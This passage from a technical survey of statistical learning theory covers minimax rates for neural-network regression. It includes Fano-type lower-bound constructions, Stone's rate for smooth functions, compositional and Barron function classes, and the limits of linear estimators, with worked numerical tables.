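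For a standard Gaussian input, the average of max(0, xⱼ)² is 1/2. The average product of two different units is 1/(2π), because each has a mean of 1/√(2π). Take two candidates whose sets of active inputs differ in h places. Both have k active inputs, so h/2 of the differences in the strings are +1 and h/2 are −1. The cross terms then add up to exactly −h/(2π), and the squared distance is

(V/k)²·h·(1/2 − 1/(2π)) ≈ 0.34·hV²/k².

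When h is between k/5 and 2k, every squared distance lies between 0.068V²/k and 0.68V²/k. The distances differ by at most a factor of √10, about 3.2, whatever k, d, n and L are, so the local argument works.

Two candidates have a KL divergence of at most 0.34nV²/(σ²k). If the number of candidates has a logarithm of at least (k/4)·log d, the same balance as for the sine units gives

k ≈ 1.65·(V/σ)·√(n/log d),

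and the minimax risk is at least about σV√(log(d)/n)/200. This confirms the theorem with an explicit constant, as long as the construction has enough inputs to supply the k active units.

### How far the construction reaches

The counting lemma requires k ≤ d/10. Since k grows like √(n/log d), the number of examples n can be at most of order d² log d when V and σ are fixed. Golestaneh and colleagues note that a smaller error requires a larger d and hence a wider network. The theorem requires only that d be large enough, and the paper suggests d ≥ 10. With ten inputs, though, only one unit can be active, and at V = σ the construction covers only one example.

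A slip in the counting step shortens the range further. The lemma guarantees √(d choose k) strings, but the proof uses (d choose k). With the square root, the logarithm of the count is at least (k/2)·log(d/k), and this reaches the claimed (k/4)·log d only if k ≤ √d. The theorem, with its factor √(log d), therefore follows for n up to order d·log d. For larger k, the argument still works with log(d/k) in place of log d. The rate 1/√n then holds until n is of order d², but the logarithm shrinks to a constant.

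There is also a lower limit, because at least one unit has to be active. The table gives the range for 10,000 inputs, L = 10 and σ = 1.

| Average layer norm | V | Smallest n | Largest n with the factor √(log d) | Largest n with the rate 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 3.5 million | 35 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 34,000 | 1.7 million |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 1 | 880 | 44,000 |
| 2 | 1,024 | none | none | 1 |

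A large V raises the bound but narrows the range of sample sizes for which it is proved. At a layer norm of 2, the formula gives a bound a thousand times larger than at a norm of 1, but the construction proves it for almost no sample size. At a norm of 1/2, the candidates are so close to zero that detecting them takes at least a few million examples. With fewer, the zero function is about as good an estimate as any.

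No choice of candidates within this family can give a lower bound of order 1/√n for all n. The constructed networks are linear in the weights w₁, …, w_d, with known features max(0, x₁), …, max(0, x_d), and ordinary least squares on those features has a risk of about σ²d/n when n is much larger than d. With σ = V = 1, the formulas √(log(d)/n) and d/n are equal at n = d²/log d, so the range in which the construction works ends there, up to logarithmic factors.

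### Upper bounds for networks with bounded total weight

Golestaneh and colleagues present their result as matching an upper bound from *Statistical Guarantees for Regularized Neural Networks* (Taheri, Xie and Lederer, 2020). Taheri and colleagues write a ReLU network as κ·g, where κ ≥ 0 is a scale and the absolute values of all the weights in g, over all layers, add up to at most 1. Their estimator minimises the mean squared error on the training data plus a penalty λκ.

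The proof needs λ to be at least as large as the strongest correlation that any network g of total weight 1 can have with pure noise. When that holds, the penalty outweighs whatever the estimator could gain by fitting noise. If the target is κ*·g*, the squared error at the training inputs is, with high probability, at most of order

κ*·(2/L)ᴸ·‖x‖ₙ·√(L·log(2P))·log(2n)/√n.

Here P is the total number of weights, and ‖x‖ₙ is the root mean square length of the training inputs. P has almost no effect on the bound. The paper's example network has 100 inputs, ten hidden layers of 50 units, and 27,550 weights. Doubling its width multiplies P by 3.6 but raises the bound by only about 6%.

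When κ* is fixed, the bound falls with depth because the class of functions shrinks as L grows, though Taheri and colleagues take the fall as encouraging for very deep networks. A fixed function needs a larger κ* in a deeper network, since the weights have to share one allowance across more layers. For a single unit V·max(0, x₁), the smallest κ* is V(L + 1)ᴸ⁺¹, so the product κ*(2/L)ᴸ rises from 8V with one hidden layer to about 29,000V with ten.

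The upper and lower bounds agree on the power of n, apart from a factor log n, but not on the dependence on d. For standard Gaussian inputs, the factor ‖x‖ₙ in the upper bound is about √d, whereas the lower bound grows only like √(log d). The bounds also limit the weights differently. Golestaneh and colleagues limit each row of W⁰ separately, while Taheri and colleagues penalize all the rows together. Under the joint penalty, a collapsed network with k active units has a κ* proportional to k, at least when the first layer computes the k units separately. The hard targets have k of order √n, so the upper bound for them does not shrink with n. Both theorems can be correct, but together they don't determine the minimax risk of a single class.

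Taheri and colleagues mostly analyze error at the training inputs. They extend this to new inputs, bounding the test error by 1.01σ², where σ² is the noise variance, plus terms that shrink as the number of examples grows. As stated, this bound allows a squared estimation error of up to 0.01σ² however many examples there are. The factor of 1.01 comes from a loose inequality in the proof and is unnecessary, because the noise in a new example is independent of the fitted function.

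*Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks* (2018), by Barron and Klusowski, who also gave the sine construction, provides a closer match. Its upper bounds for deep networks add up weights along paths. A path runs from one input through one unit in each layer to the output, and its weight is the product of the absolute weights along it. The path weight of a network is the sum over all its paths. Barron and Klusowski sampled random paths, much as the argument for one hidden layer samples units, and showed that a sparse network built from them approximates the original. The resulting risk bound is of order √(L³·log(d)/n), times a factor that depends on the path weights of the network and its parts. Here L counts the layers of weights and d is the number of units per layer.

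The path weight of a deep network can stay small even when the product of its layer norms is very large. Suppose every intermediate layer has the same 2 × 2 weight matrix, with rows (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 0.5). This matrix equals its own square, so the path weight does not grow with depth. The matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, is 1.25, so a bound that multiplies the spectral norms of 50 such layers contains a factor of about 70,000.

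Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, sharpened the dependence on depth. They first show that any ReLU network of path weight V is equal to a network in which the absolute weights into every unit add up to 1 and the inputs carry a factor of V. Each unit then outputs at most a weighted average of the units below it, passed through a ReLU. An average of several functions can't correlate with noise more strongly than the best of them, so the search for the strongest correlation passes down the layers to the inputs. The freedom of sign adds log 2 per layer. If V also bounds the network's outputs, as it does for inputs in [−1, 1]ᵈ, the least-squares estimator has risk at most

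2V(σ + 4V)·√(2(L·log 2 + log(2d))/n).

This bound holds for new inputs, at any width and for any distribution of inputs on the cube. With L = 10 and input dimension d = 10⁶, the term in the inner brackets is about 21, compared with about 13,800 for L³·log d in the earlier bound.

Every network in the class of Golestaneh and colleagues has a path weight of at most V, so this upper bound covers their class on the cube. Their construction also works with uniform inputs on the cube, where 0.34 becomes 5/48 and the lower bound is about σV√(log(d)/n)/350. For a fixed depth and V no larger than σ, the two bounds therefore scale the same way with n and d, over the range that the construction covers. Their constants differ widely, however. With V = σ = 1, five layers of weights, 10,000 inputs and 10,000 examples, the lower bound is about 0.00008 and the upper bound is 0.52. The upper bound is uninformative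 in this case, because always returning zero has a risk of at most 1/6.

The division step that Du and colleagues used to get the rate 1/n for linear networks can't help here, because the class contains exponentially many functions that differ from one another by about the estimation error.

The 2019 paper of Barron and Klusowski also uses Fano's inequality to bound the metric entropy from above. If the class contained too many functions at a given distance from one another, no estimator could achieve the risk that least squares is proven to achieve. The metric entropy at accuracy ε is therefore at most of order V²(L + log d)/ε². Golestaneh and colleagues use a packing to prove a lower bound of order V²·log(d)/δ², at distances δ that their construction can reach. At those accuracies, the metric entropy grows like ε^(−2), and the balance equation then gives a rate of 1/√n.

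### Why 1/n and 1/√n both hold

The table summarizes the results for the collapsed networks with 1,000 inputs and σ = V = 1, ignoring constants. The second column is the error that the limit on total weight guarantees, and the third is the error from counting the d weights.

| n | √(log(d)/n) | d/n | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 1 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.1 | 0.026 |
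| 100,000 | 0.0083 | 0.01 | 0.0083 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0026 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00083 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Up to about 145,000 examples, there are too few data to estimate all the weights, and the limit on their total size mainly determines the error. Beyond that, the learner has enough data to estimate each weight separately, and the error falls like 1/n. The same class of functions therefore has two different rates, depending on the sample size.

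The same holds for the full class of Golestaneh and colleagues once the architecture is fixed. If the inputs come from a bounded region, least squares then has a risk of order log(n)/n for large n, as in the upper bound of Deng and colleagues. This is much smaller than the lower bound, which says that no estimator can guarantee a risk below a multiple of V√(log(d)/n). The two results don't conflict, because the lower bound is for deep networks whose input dimension d must grow with n.

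Golestaneh and colleagues call 1/√n the "correct rate" in deep learning without additional assumptions. They say that results with a rate of 1/n rely on very strict conditions, such as weights of at most one and bounded functions. But their own class of networks also bounds every weight, and the slower rate comes from letting the number of input variables grow with the sample size.

They also offer the theorem as support for the belief that deep learning needs more data than classical methods such as linear regression, but the proof does not support that comparison. Its hard cases are linear regressions on the features max(0, xⱼ), and neither depth nor non-linearity makes them hard. Klusowski and Barron point out that their own rates resemble those for linear regression with many inputs. A classical method that has to find small coefficients among thousands of inputs is also limited to the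 1/√n rate, while the error of a deep network with few inputs and a fixed number of weights eventually falls faster than that.

Klusowski and Barron don't limit the number of units, so a bound based on the number of weights never takes over at large n. Their sine construction with v₀ = 1 has only d units and, like the ReLU construction, stops working when n is of order d². Letting each unit combine two inputs raises the number of available units to about d²/2 and extends the range to n of order d⁴. For 1,000 inputs, the limit rises from a million examples to a trillion, ignoring constants.

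## Lower bounds for the functions that networks are used to approximate

The lower bounds for ReLU networks used hard targets that were themselves networks. In practice, nobody knows that the target is a network. The price of a house, for example, is some function of its measurements, and a network is only a flexible way to fit that function. In such cases, theorists define the class of targets by a property such as smoothness and treat a network as one of many possible estimators.

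### Smooth functions and Stone's rate

Suppose that f* takes d inputs from the unit cube and has s derivatives, all smaller than a fixed constant. Chen (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression Based on Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, credits the minimax rate for this class to the statistician Charles Stone, who published it in 1982:

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The balance equation gives the same rate from the metric entropy ε^(−d/s), but a direct construction presented by Jiao and colleagues shows more clearly why the problem is hard.

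We divide the cube into mᵈ equal cells of side 1/m and place in each a copy of the same smooth bump, which falls to zero at the cell's edge. Narrowing a bump by a factor of m multiplies its s-th derivative by mˢ, so the bumps can be at most about m^(−s) high if that derivative is to stay bounded. Each candidate function is the sum of a subset of these bumps.

The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma gives at least 2^(mᵈ/8) of these on-off patterns, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of the cells. Each differing cell adds the squared height times the cell's volume, about m^(−2s)·m^(−d), to the squared distance between two candidates, so the total is of order m^(−2s). The data carry at most order n·m^(−2s)/σ² of information about the pattern, and the logarithm of the number of patterns is of order mᵈ. By Fano's inequality, a wrong guess is likely as long as the information is a small fraction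 of that logarithm, so m can be as small as order (n/σ²)^(1/(2s+d)). With m of that order and σ fixed, the squared error m^(−2s) is Stone's rate.

We can also see this from a single cell, which receives about n/mᵈ examples. Averaging them leaves a noise variance of about σ²mᵈ/n, and a bump is hard to detect if its squared height is below that. The learner has to estimate about n^(d/(2s+d)) switches, and as in parameter counting, the squared error is that number divided by n. Unlike the parameter count of a fixed network, the number of switches grows with n. With s = 2, d = 10 and a million examples, there are about 19,000 switches, which gives a squared error of 0.019 if we ignore constants.

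Halving the squared error multiplies the required sample by 2^((2s+d)/(2s)). The table uses s = 2 and sets all constants to one.

| Inputs | Rate | Data needed to halve the squared error | Examples for a squared error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−0.8) | 2.4 times as much | 320 |
| 10 | n^(−0.286) | 11 times as much | 10 million |
| 100 | n^(−0.038) | 67 million times as much | 10⁵² |

With 100 inputs, even two cells per side make 10³⁰ cells, nearly all of which contain no examples.

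The constants in these lower bounds can be very small, though. Consider functions of ten inputs whose slope never exceeds 1, so s = 1, and let each bump be the distance to the nearest face of its cell. Most of a ten-dimensional cell lies close to a face, so the mean square of the bump is only 1/264 of the cell's squared side. If the bumps point up or down instead of being on or off, Assouad's method with σ = 1 and two cells per side gives a lower bound of 0.00024 at 270,000 examples. Three cells per side give 0.00011 at 35 million. The bound falls by a factor of 2.25 while the sample grows by a factor of 130, which matches the rate n^(−1/6). But n^(−1/6) itself is 0.12 at 270,000 examples, about 500 times the proven bound. In this example, the curse of dimensionality means that the lower bound falls slowly, but the error may already be small.

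### Networks that attain Stone's rate

Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that least squares over fully connected ReLU networks attains Stone's rate with no logarithmic factor, for any distribution of the inputs on the cube. Earlier results for networks had extra powers of log n in the rate.

Most of these proofs build a network that finds the grid cell containing the input, looks up the coefficients of a Taylor polynomial for that cell, and evaluates the polynomial. A finer grid requires more accurate coefficients, and the extra logarithms arise because storing each coefficient separately takes a number of digits that grows like log m. But the coefficients of a smooth function change in a regular way from one cell to the next, so Nagler stores only their higher-order differences, with one digit for each.

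A network of width N and depth L built this way has an error of order (N²L²·log N)^(−s/d) at the worst input, and no ReLU network of that size with similarly bounded weights can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The regression theorem requires N²L²·log N to be of order n^(d/(2s+d)), which is the number of switches in the bump construction. For s = 2, d = 10 and a million examples, a network with one hidden layer of 68 units meets this condition, again ignoring constants, and so does one with 83 layers of two units. The deep network has far fewer weights, but each must be specified more precisely, so it is no easier to learn.

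The theorem covers any network whose training error is close enough to the smallest in its class, which gradient descent may not reach.

### Structure that speeds up learning

No estimator can beat Stone's rate over all smooth functions, so a faster guarantee needs a smaller class of functions or more favourable inputs. Jiao and colleagues describe a case where the inputs lie on a smooth surface of dimension k inside the cube, and k replaces d in the rate. With d = 100, k = 5 and s = 2, halving the error takes 4.8 times as much data instead of 67 million times as much. The constant in front of the rate can still depend on d and on how sharply the surface bends.

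Structure in the target can help even when the inputs fill the whole cube. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, studies functions composed of simpler ones,

f* = g_q ∘ … ∘ g₁ ∘ g₀,

where gᵢ may have many outputs, but each of them depends on at most tᵢ variables and has βᵢ derivatives. The number βᵢ need not be whole. A function with β = 1/2, such as a square root, changes by at most a multiple of the square root of the distance moved.

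The rate depends on how errors travel through the later functions. A function with at least one derivative passes on a small error roughly in proportion. A square root turns an error of 0.0001 into one of up to 0.01. Schmidt-Hieber therefore assigns each stage an effective smoothness βᵢ*, which is βᵢ multiplied by min(β_l, 1) for every later stage l. The rate is that of the slowest stage:

φₙ = the largest of n^(−2βᵢ*/(2βᵢ* + tᵢ)) over i = 0, …, q.

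For example, suppose a function combines 128 inputs two at a time, as in a knockout tournament, and each pairwise function has two derivatives. Every stage has β* = 2 and t = 2, so the rate is n^(−2/3) and halving the error takes 2.8 times the data. For an arbitrary function of 128 inputs with two derivatives, halving the error takes 8.6 billion times the data. In an additive model, f* is a sum of d functions of one input each. The rate is n^(−2β/(2β+1)) for any d, because the final sum is infinitely smooth and does not slow the rate even though it involves all d variables. With two derivatives, the rate is n^(−0.8).

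A rough outer function slows the rate at which a composition can be learned. If an inner function of ten variables has two derivatives and the outer function is smooth, the rate is n^(−2/7). If the outer function is instead a square root, the effective smoothness falls from 2 to 1 and the rate slows to n^(−1/6). Halving the error then takes 64 times as much data, compared with about 11 times when the outer function is smooth.

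### The lower bound for composed functions

Schmidt-Hieber's lower bound uses the grid of bumps in the slowest stage, j. The stages before it pass the first tⱼ inputs through unchanged. Stage j switches bumps on and off on a grid in those tⱼ variables, each of height m^(−βⱼ). Every later stage l raises its input to the power min(β_l, 1), which is the roughest operation the class allows there.

Since the bumps do not overlap, raising their sum to a power gives the sum of the bumps each raised to that power. Their heights become m^(−βⱼ*), and the argument for smooth functions, with tⱼ in place of d and βⱼ* in place of s, then gives a lower bound of order φₙ for every estimator.

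The proof assumes that tᵢ is never larger than the number of inputs or the number of variables at any earlier stage, so that enough variables reach stage j. It also assumes that the bound on the derivatives is large enough for the class to contain these functions.

### The sparse network estimator

For the upper bound, Schmidt-Hieber uses least squares over ReLU networks in which all weights lie between −1 and 1 and only about nφₙ·log(n) of them are nonzero. The network can have many more weights in total than there are examples, because the error depends on the number of nonzero weights. The depth must be at least of order log n.

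Depth lets networks of piecewise linear units approximate smooth functions with few units. Composing tent functions produces sawtooth waves with 1, 2, 4, … peaks. With heights 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, …, these waves sum to x(1 − x) in the limit, and the first ten come within one four-millionth of it. The product xy is a difference of two such curves plus linear terms, so networks can also approximate products, and therefore polynomials. A separate polynomial on each small cube can then approximate any smooth function.

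At a depth of order log n, the estimator's risk is at most a constant times φₙ·log³(n). Schmidt-Hieber thinks the log³(n) factor is probably an artefact of the proof, but it is large at realistic sample sizes. For an additive model with two derivatives and a million examples, φₙ is 0.000016 and φₙ·log³(n) is 0.042. Chen later replaced the sparse networks with fully connected ones, but measured error by a distance between probability distributions instead of the squared error.

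The theorem also covers imperfect training. Let Δ be the expected gap between the training error of the fitted network and the smallest training error in its class. If Δ is larger than the error bound for exact least squares, the risk is bounded above and below by constant multiples of Δ. An algorithm that stops far from the best fit therefore loses the fast rate. The fast rate also requires an estimator that can exploit the composition, and Schmidt-Hieber shows that a standard wavelet method cannot.

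The lower bound for learning also implies a lower bound on network size. If very small networks could approximate every smooth function, least squares over those networks would beat Stone's rate, which is impossible. Schmidt-Hieber concludes that sparse networks with bounded weights need at least about ε^(−d/s) nonzero weights to approximate every function in the class to within ε, up to factors for depth and logarithms. For ε = 0.1, s = 2 and d = 10 inputs, ε^(−d/s) is 100,000.

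### Constants that grow with dimension

The *Annals of Statistics* published the paper in 2020 with comments by other researchers. In their comment, Behrooz Ghorbani, Song Mei, Theodor Misiakiewicz and Andrea Montanari pointed out that the constants can grow with the dimension even when the exponent of n does not.

The paper's own formulas show how large they can be. To approximate a function of t variables with β derivatives, Schmidt-Hieber's construction allows a number of nonzero weights that contains the factor

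141·(t + β + 1)^(t+3).

With β = 2, this factor is about 36,000 for one variable and 4 × 10¹⁶ for ten. The bound on the estimation error is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, so it contains the same factor. For an additive model with 100 inputs, the general proof treats the final sum as an arbitrary function of 100 variables with 200 derivatives, which makes the factor about 10²⁵⁷. The factor is avoidable here because a network can add its inputs exactly with a single layer of weights. It is harder to dismiss when a stage combines many variables in a complicated way.

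Schmidt-Hieber does not try to minimise the constants, and suggests that large ones may be the reason deep learning outperforms other methods only on large samples. Nagler's construction shows that part of the growth came from the method of proof, since the constants in its approximation theorem grow only polynomially with the number of inputs. The constant in Nagler's regression bound still depends on the dimension in an unspecified way.

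### Functions with a limited Fourier norm

We can think of a function f in the Barron class defined by Fourier transforms as a mixture of waves cos(2πω·x), where the vector ω gives the frequency along each input. A wave of amplitude c contributes |c|·(1 + |ω|)ˢ to a total that may not exceed 1. The number s now determines how heavily the class penalises high frequencies. Andrew Barron introduced the class with s = 1 in 1993.

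Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, prove that the minimax rate is

n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)),

up to logarithmic factors. Their hard functions consist of waves instead of bumps. They take all frequency vectors whose entries are whole numbers between −R and R, with a positive first entry so that ω and −ω, which give the same cosine, do not both appear. There are M = R(2R + 1)^(d−1) of these vectors, which is of order Rᵈ. Like the sine units of Klusowski and Barron, two different waves have an average product of zero, so squared distances add up over the waves that differ.

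Each candidate gives every active wave 1/M of the total cost and leaves the others out. The amplitude of an active wave is then (1 + |ω|)^(−s)/M, and its average square is at least of order R^(−2s)/M². The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma again supplies 2^(M/8) patterns that differ in at least M/8 places. There are therefore at least 2^(cRᵈ) candidates, for some constant c, and any two are at a squared distance of at least order

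M × R^(−2s)/M² = R^(−d−2s).

To get from these candidates to the rate, Ma and Yang use the covering argument of Yang and Barron. Their cover of the class has slightly more members than necessary, so the lower bound loses a power of log n. A small change to the candidates avoids the loss. Keep only the waves with at least one entry above R/2 in size, which are about half of them or more. All the active waves then have similar sizes, and every candidate lies within a squared distance of order R^(−d−2s) of the zero function. The information in the data is at most of order n·R^(−d−2s)/σ², and the logarithm of the number of candidates is of order Rᵈ. Setting the two equal with σ fixed gives

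R = n^(1/(2d+2s)),

and the squared error R^(−d−2s) is the stated rate, with no logarithm.

For the upper bound, Ma and Yang start from a known result that N waves can approximate any function in the class to within about N^(−1/2−s/d). A ReLU network 21 units wide can approximate one cosine, and placing many of these side by side gives a deep network with about n^(d/(2d+2s)) nonzero weights. Least squares over such networks attains the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, which settles the exponent. With ten inputs, s = 1, Gaussian noise and a million examples, the rate is 0.0005, but the logarithmic factors multiply it by more than 200,000. The resulting bound is above 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at that sample size, because always predicting zero has an error of at most 1 in this class.

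### Shallow networks with powers of ReLU

The other Barron class consists of limits of wide networks with one hidden layer and bounded total weight. Li, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Shallow ReLU^s Networks in L^p-Type and Sobolev Spaces*, study it for units that output max(0, z) raised to a power k. Ordinary ReLU units have k = 1, and higher powers give smoother functions. The minimax risk is at least of order

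n^(−(d+2k+1)/(2d+2k+1)).

For k = 1 the exponent is (d + 3)/(2d + 3), which Li and colleagues credit to earlier work by Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak.

The estimator minimises the training error plus a penalty on the path weight of the network. For targets with at least k + (d + 1)/2 bounded derivatives, which all belong to the class, its squared error is at most of order log(n) times the same rate. The hidden layer needs at least about n^(d/(2d+2k+1)) units, and the bound also holds for wider layers. With ten inputs, k = 1 and a million examples, this is about 400 units. For targets with fewer derivatives, the same kind of estimator attains Stone's rate up to a factor of log n, if the number of derivatives is whole and the penalty has the right strength.

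### Why both exponents approach one half

The two Barron rates and Stone's rate have a simple connection. If we put s + d/2 derivatives into Stone's formula, we get

2(s + d/2)/(2(s + d/2) + d) = (d + 2s)/(2d + 2s),

which is the exponent of Ma and Yang. The exponent of Li and colleagues corresponds to k + (d + 1)/2 derivatives. In both cases the number of derivatives grows like d/2, so as d increases the exponent tends to d/(2d) = 1/2.

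Individual functions in the Fourier class can be much rougher than this. A single bump of width 1/m can be about m^(−s) high, as in the smooth class with s derivatives. But if all mᵈ cells hold bumps with random signs, the limit on their combined norm typically lowers the height to m^(−s−d/2). With s = 1, ten inputs and two cells per side, a single bump can be about 1/2 high, while each bump in a full grid can be only about 1/64 high, ignoring constants. The smooth class has no such joint limit, so every cell can hold a bump of full height. The lower bounds depend on the full grid, so a class that contains rough functions can still have a fast rate.

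The table compares the classes, with two derivatives in the first three rows and s = 1 for the Fourier class.

| Class of targets | Exponent, 10 inputs | Exponent, 100 inputs | Data to halve the error, 10 inputs | Data to halve the error, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any smooth function | 0.286 | 0.038 | 11 times | 67 million times |
| Inputs combined two at a time | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2.8 times | 2.8 times |
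| Sum of one-input functions | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 times | 2.4 times |
| Fourier class | 0.545 | 0.505 | 3.6 times | 3.9 times |
| Shallow ReLU networks | 0.565 | 0.507 | 3.4 times | 3.9 times |

The limit of 1/2 also follows from counting waves. Without an extra penalty on high frequencies, the hardest case is the same as for networks with bounded total weight. It has about √n waves, each just small enough for the noise to hide, which gives an error of about 1/√n. The penalty lowers this error only if the hard functions have to use high frequencies. With many inputs they do not, because the number of waves grows like Rᵈ and a very small R already supplies enough. At a million examples and s = 1, the formula for R gives 1.9 for ten inputs and 1.07 for 100. Rᵈ is then about 530 for ten inputs and 930 for 100, compared with √n = 1,000.

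The construction uses only whole-number frequencies, so R cannot be 1.07. For 100 inputs there are about 10⁴⁷ waves with R = 1, and the learner's main difficulty is finding the few that are active. Klusowski and Barron's sparse construction covers this case and has a rate of 1/√n with a logarithmic factor. By the formula, Ma and Yang's construction reaches R = 2 at about four million examples for ten inputs and about 10⁶¹ examples for 100.

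## Lower bounds for particular ways of training

The minimax lower bounds given so far hold for every estimator, including searches that no computer could finish. Practitioners use far fewer methods, and a proof that covers only some of them can use their limitations to give a larger lower bound. Some of these proofs show that one method fails on targets that another learns easily.

### Methods that are linear in the outputs

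An estimator is linear if its prediction at x is a weighted sum of the training outputs,

f̂(x) = Y₁φ₁(x) + … + Yₙφₙ(x),

where the functions φᵢ may depend on the training inputs but not on the outputs. Kernel ridge regression has this form, including regression with the neural tangent kernel, and so do local averaging and least squares on fixed features. Training a network generally does not, because the hidden units change in response to the outputs.

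Parities show the limits of fixed functions φᵢ. Suppose the input is 30 random signs and the target is the product of four of them, which gives 27,405 possible targets. Each has an average square of 1, and the average product of any two is zero. Once the training inputs are known, a linear method can predict only combinations of n fixed functions. These can account for at most n of the 27,405 units of the targets' total squared length. With 10,000 examples, the squared error averaged over the targets is at least 1 − 10,000/27,405 ≈ 0.64, even without noise. Ganguli and Constantinescu used these sizes in the experiment where kernel regression failed on a parity and a trained network learned it. No other kernel could have closed that gap for all the targets.

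Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019), in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, prove that a linear method has the same worst-case risk on a class as on its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of functions in the class. If the target is the average of f and g, then with the same inputs and noise, the method's error is the average of its errors on f and g. Because squaring is convex, the risk on the average is at most the larger of the two risks.

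The simplest example is a function on an interval that is constant except for one jump. Averaging many such steps gives a gradual slope, and in the limit the convex hull contains every function whose total rise and fall stays within a fixed amount. Linear methods have a risk of at least order 1/√n on that larger class, and therefore also on single steps, even though a step has only three unknowns: its starting level, height and position.

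Local averaging shows where the rate comes from. A window of width h blurs a jump of height 1, which adds h/12 to the squared error, and the noise adds σ²/(nh). The best window gives a total of σ/√(3n), which is 0.0058 for σ = 1 and n = 10,000. A learner that searches for the jump can locate it to within a few examples, so its squared error is of order 1/n.

Hayakawa and Suzuki prove a bound of order (log n)³/n for least squares over sparse deep networks. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than 1/√n only with more than about 24 million examples.

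The gap can be wider for sums of fixed orthogonal functions in which a few unknown coefficients are large. A linear method's choice of which coefficients to keep cannot depend on the outputs. Suppose the squares of all the coefficients after the m-th sum to at most m^(−β). Keeping the first m gives an error of order mσ²/n + m^(−β), and the best m gives n^(−β/(β+1)), which is about n^(−0.09) for β = 0.1. If the i-th largest coefficient is also at most of order 1/i², the minimax rate is still n^(−3/4) up to logarithms. Hayakawa and Suzuki show that linear methods can become arbitrarily slow in this way, but they do not prove a matching upper bound for deep networks when β is that small.

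### Roughness in unknown places and directions

The convex hull cannot explain every failure of linear methods, because some of the classes on which they are slow are already convex. Suzuki (2018), in *Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning*, studies Besov classes. Roughly, a function in such a class has s derivatives, and the p-th power of the size of the s-th derivative has a bounded average. For p = 1 a function can be very rough on a short stretch if it is smooth elsewhere. With one input and p between 1 and 2, linear methods cannot beat the rate

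n^(−(2s−v)/(2s−v+1)), with v = 2/p − 1,

while least squares over deep networks attains n^(−2s/(2s+1)) up to logarithms. In effect, the linear method loses v/2 derivatives. From p = 2 upwards the linear lower bound is no slower than the minimax rate.

To see why, write the target as a sum of orthogonal functions with coefficients θⱼ, and consider a linear method that shrinks each estimated coefficient by a fixed factor cⱼ. Its risk is the sum of

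(1 − cⱼ)²θⱼ² + cⱼ²σ²/n.

The risk depends on the target only through the squared coefficients θⱼ², and this dependence is linear. The method's worst-case risk is therefore the same whether we limit the sum of the absolute coefficients or only the sum of their squares, even though the second limit allows a much larger class of targets.

Linear methods also do poorly with many inputs because they cannot adapt to the direction in which a function varies. Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, compare the two kinds of method on functions that are limits of one-hidden-layer networks with bounded total weight. The minimax rate for this class approaches 1/√n as the number of inputs d grows, but linear methods can do no better than n^(−3/(d+3)). With ten inputs, a linear method needs 20 times as much data to halve the error, compared with 3.4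 times at the minimax rate. With 100 inputs, a linear method needs about 22 billion times as much.

Up to constants, the class of Parhi and Nowak is the convex hull of single ReLU units. The previous result and the convex-hull theorem therefore imply that a linear method has a worst-case risk of at least order n^(−3/(d+3)) even when the target is known to be one ReLU unit. By contrast, least squares over single units, which have 12 weights each when there are ten inputs, has an error of order 1/n up to logarithms.

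Schmidt-Hieber's result on wavelets is narrower. The targets are functions h(x₁ + … + x_d) of the sum of the inputs, where h has smoothness α of at most 1. The estimator expands the target in products of one-dimensional wavelets and estimates a chosen set of coefficients. With σ = 1, each coefficient it keeps adds at least 1/n to the risk, and each one it omits adds its own square. For any scale 2^(−j) there is a target with about 2^(jd) coefficients of squared size about 2^(−j(2α+d)). At the scale where this squared size equals 1/n, the risk is at least of order

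2^(jd)/n = n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

Deep networks attain the fast rate n^(−2α/(2α+1)) up to logarithms. A network can easily represent a change along the diagonal of the cube because its units can add up the inputs, but representing it with wavelets takes a huge number of them, since each occupies a small cube. A linear method can also attain the fast rate on these targets by averaging the outputs of training examples whose inputs have a similar sum, so the weakness of wavelets here comes from the choice of features rather than from linearity.

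The table gives the exponent a in an error of order n^(−a), leaving out logarithms.

| Targets | Best known upper bound | Linear methods, at best |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, one input | 1 | 0.5 |
| Besov class, one input, s = 1, p = 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Besov class, one input, s = 2, p = 1 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Networks of bounded total weight, ten inputs | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| One ReLU unit, ten inputs | 1 | 0.23 |
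| Function of the sum of ten inputs, α = 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 (fixed wavelets only) |

The upper bounds for networks again assume a nearly perfect fit, and Suzuki calls his an "ideal" bound for this reason.

### Where gradient descent can settle

Gradient descent with a large step size moves away from minima of the training error that are too sharply curved. Near a minimum, each step multiplies the displacement from it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the curvature in that direction. If λ exceeds 2/η, the displacement grows. A minimum is therefore stable if its largest curvature is at most 2/η, which is 10 for a step size of 0.2.

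Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, work out which functions a one-hidden-layer network can represent at such a minimum. Write each unit as a·max(0, u·x − t), where u has length 1. Low curvature limits the sum over units of

|a|·g(u, t),

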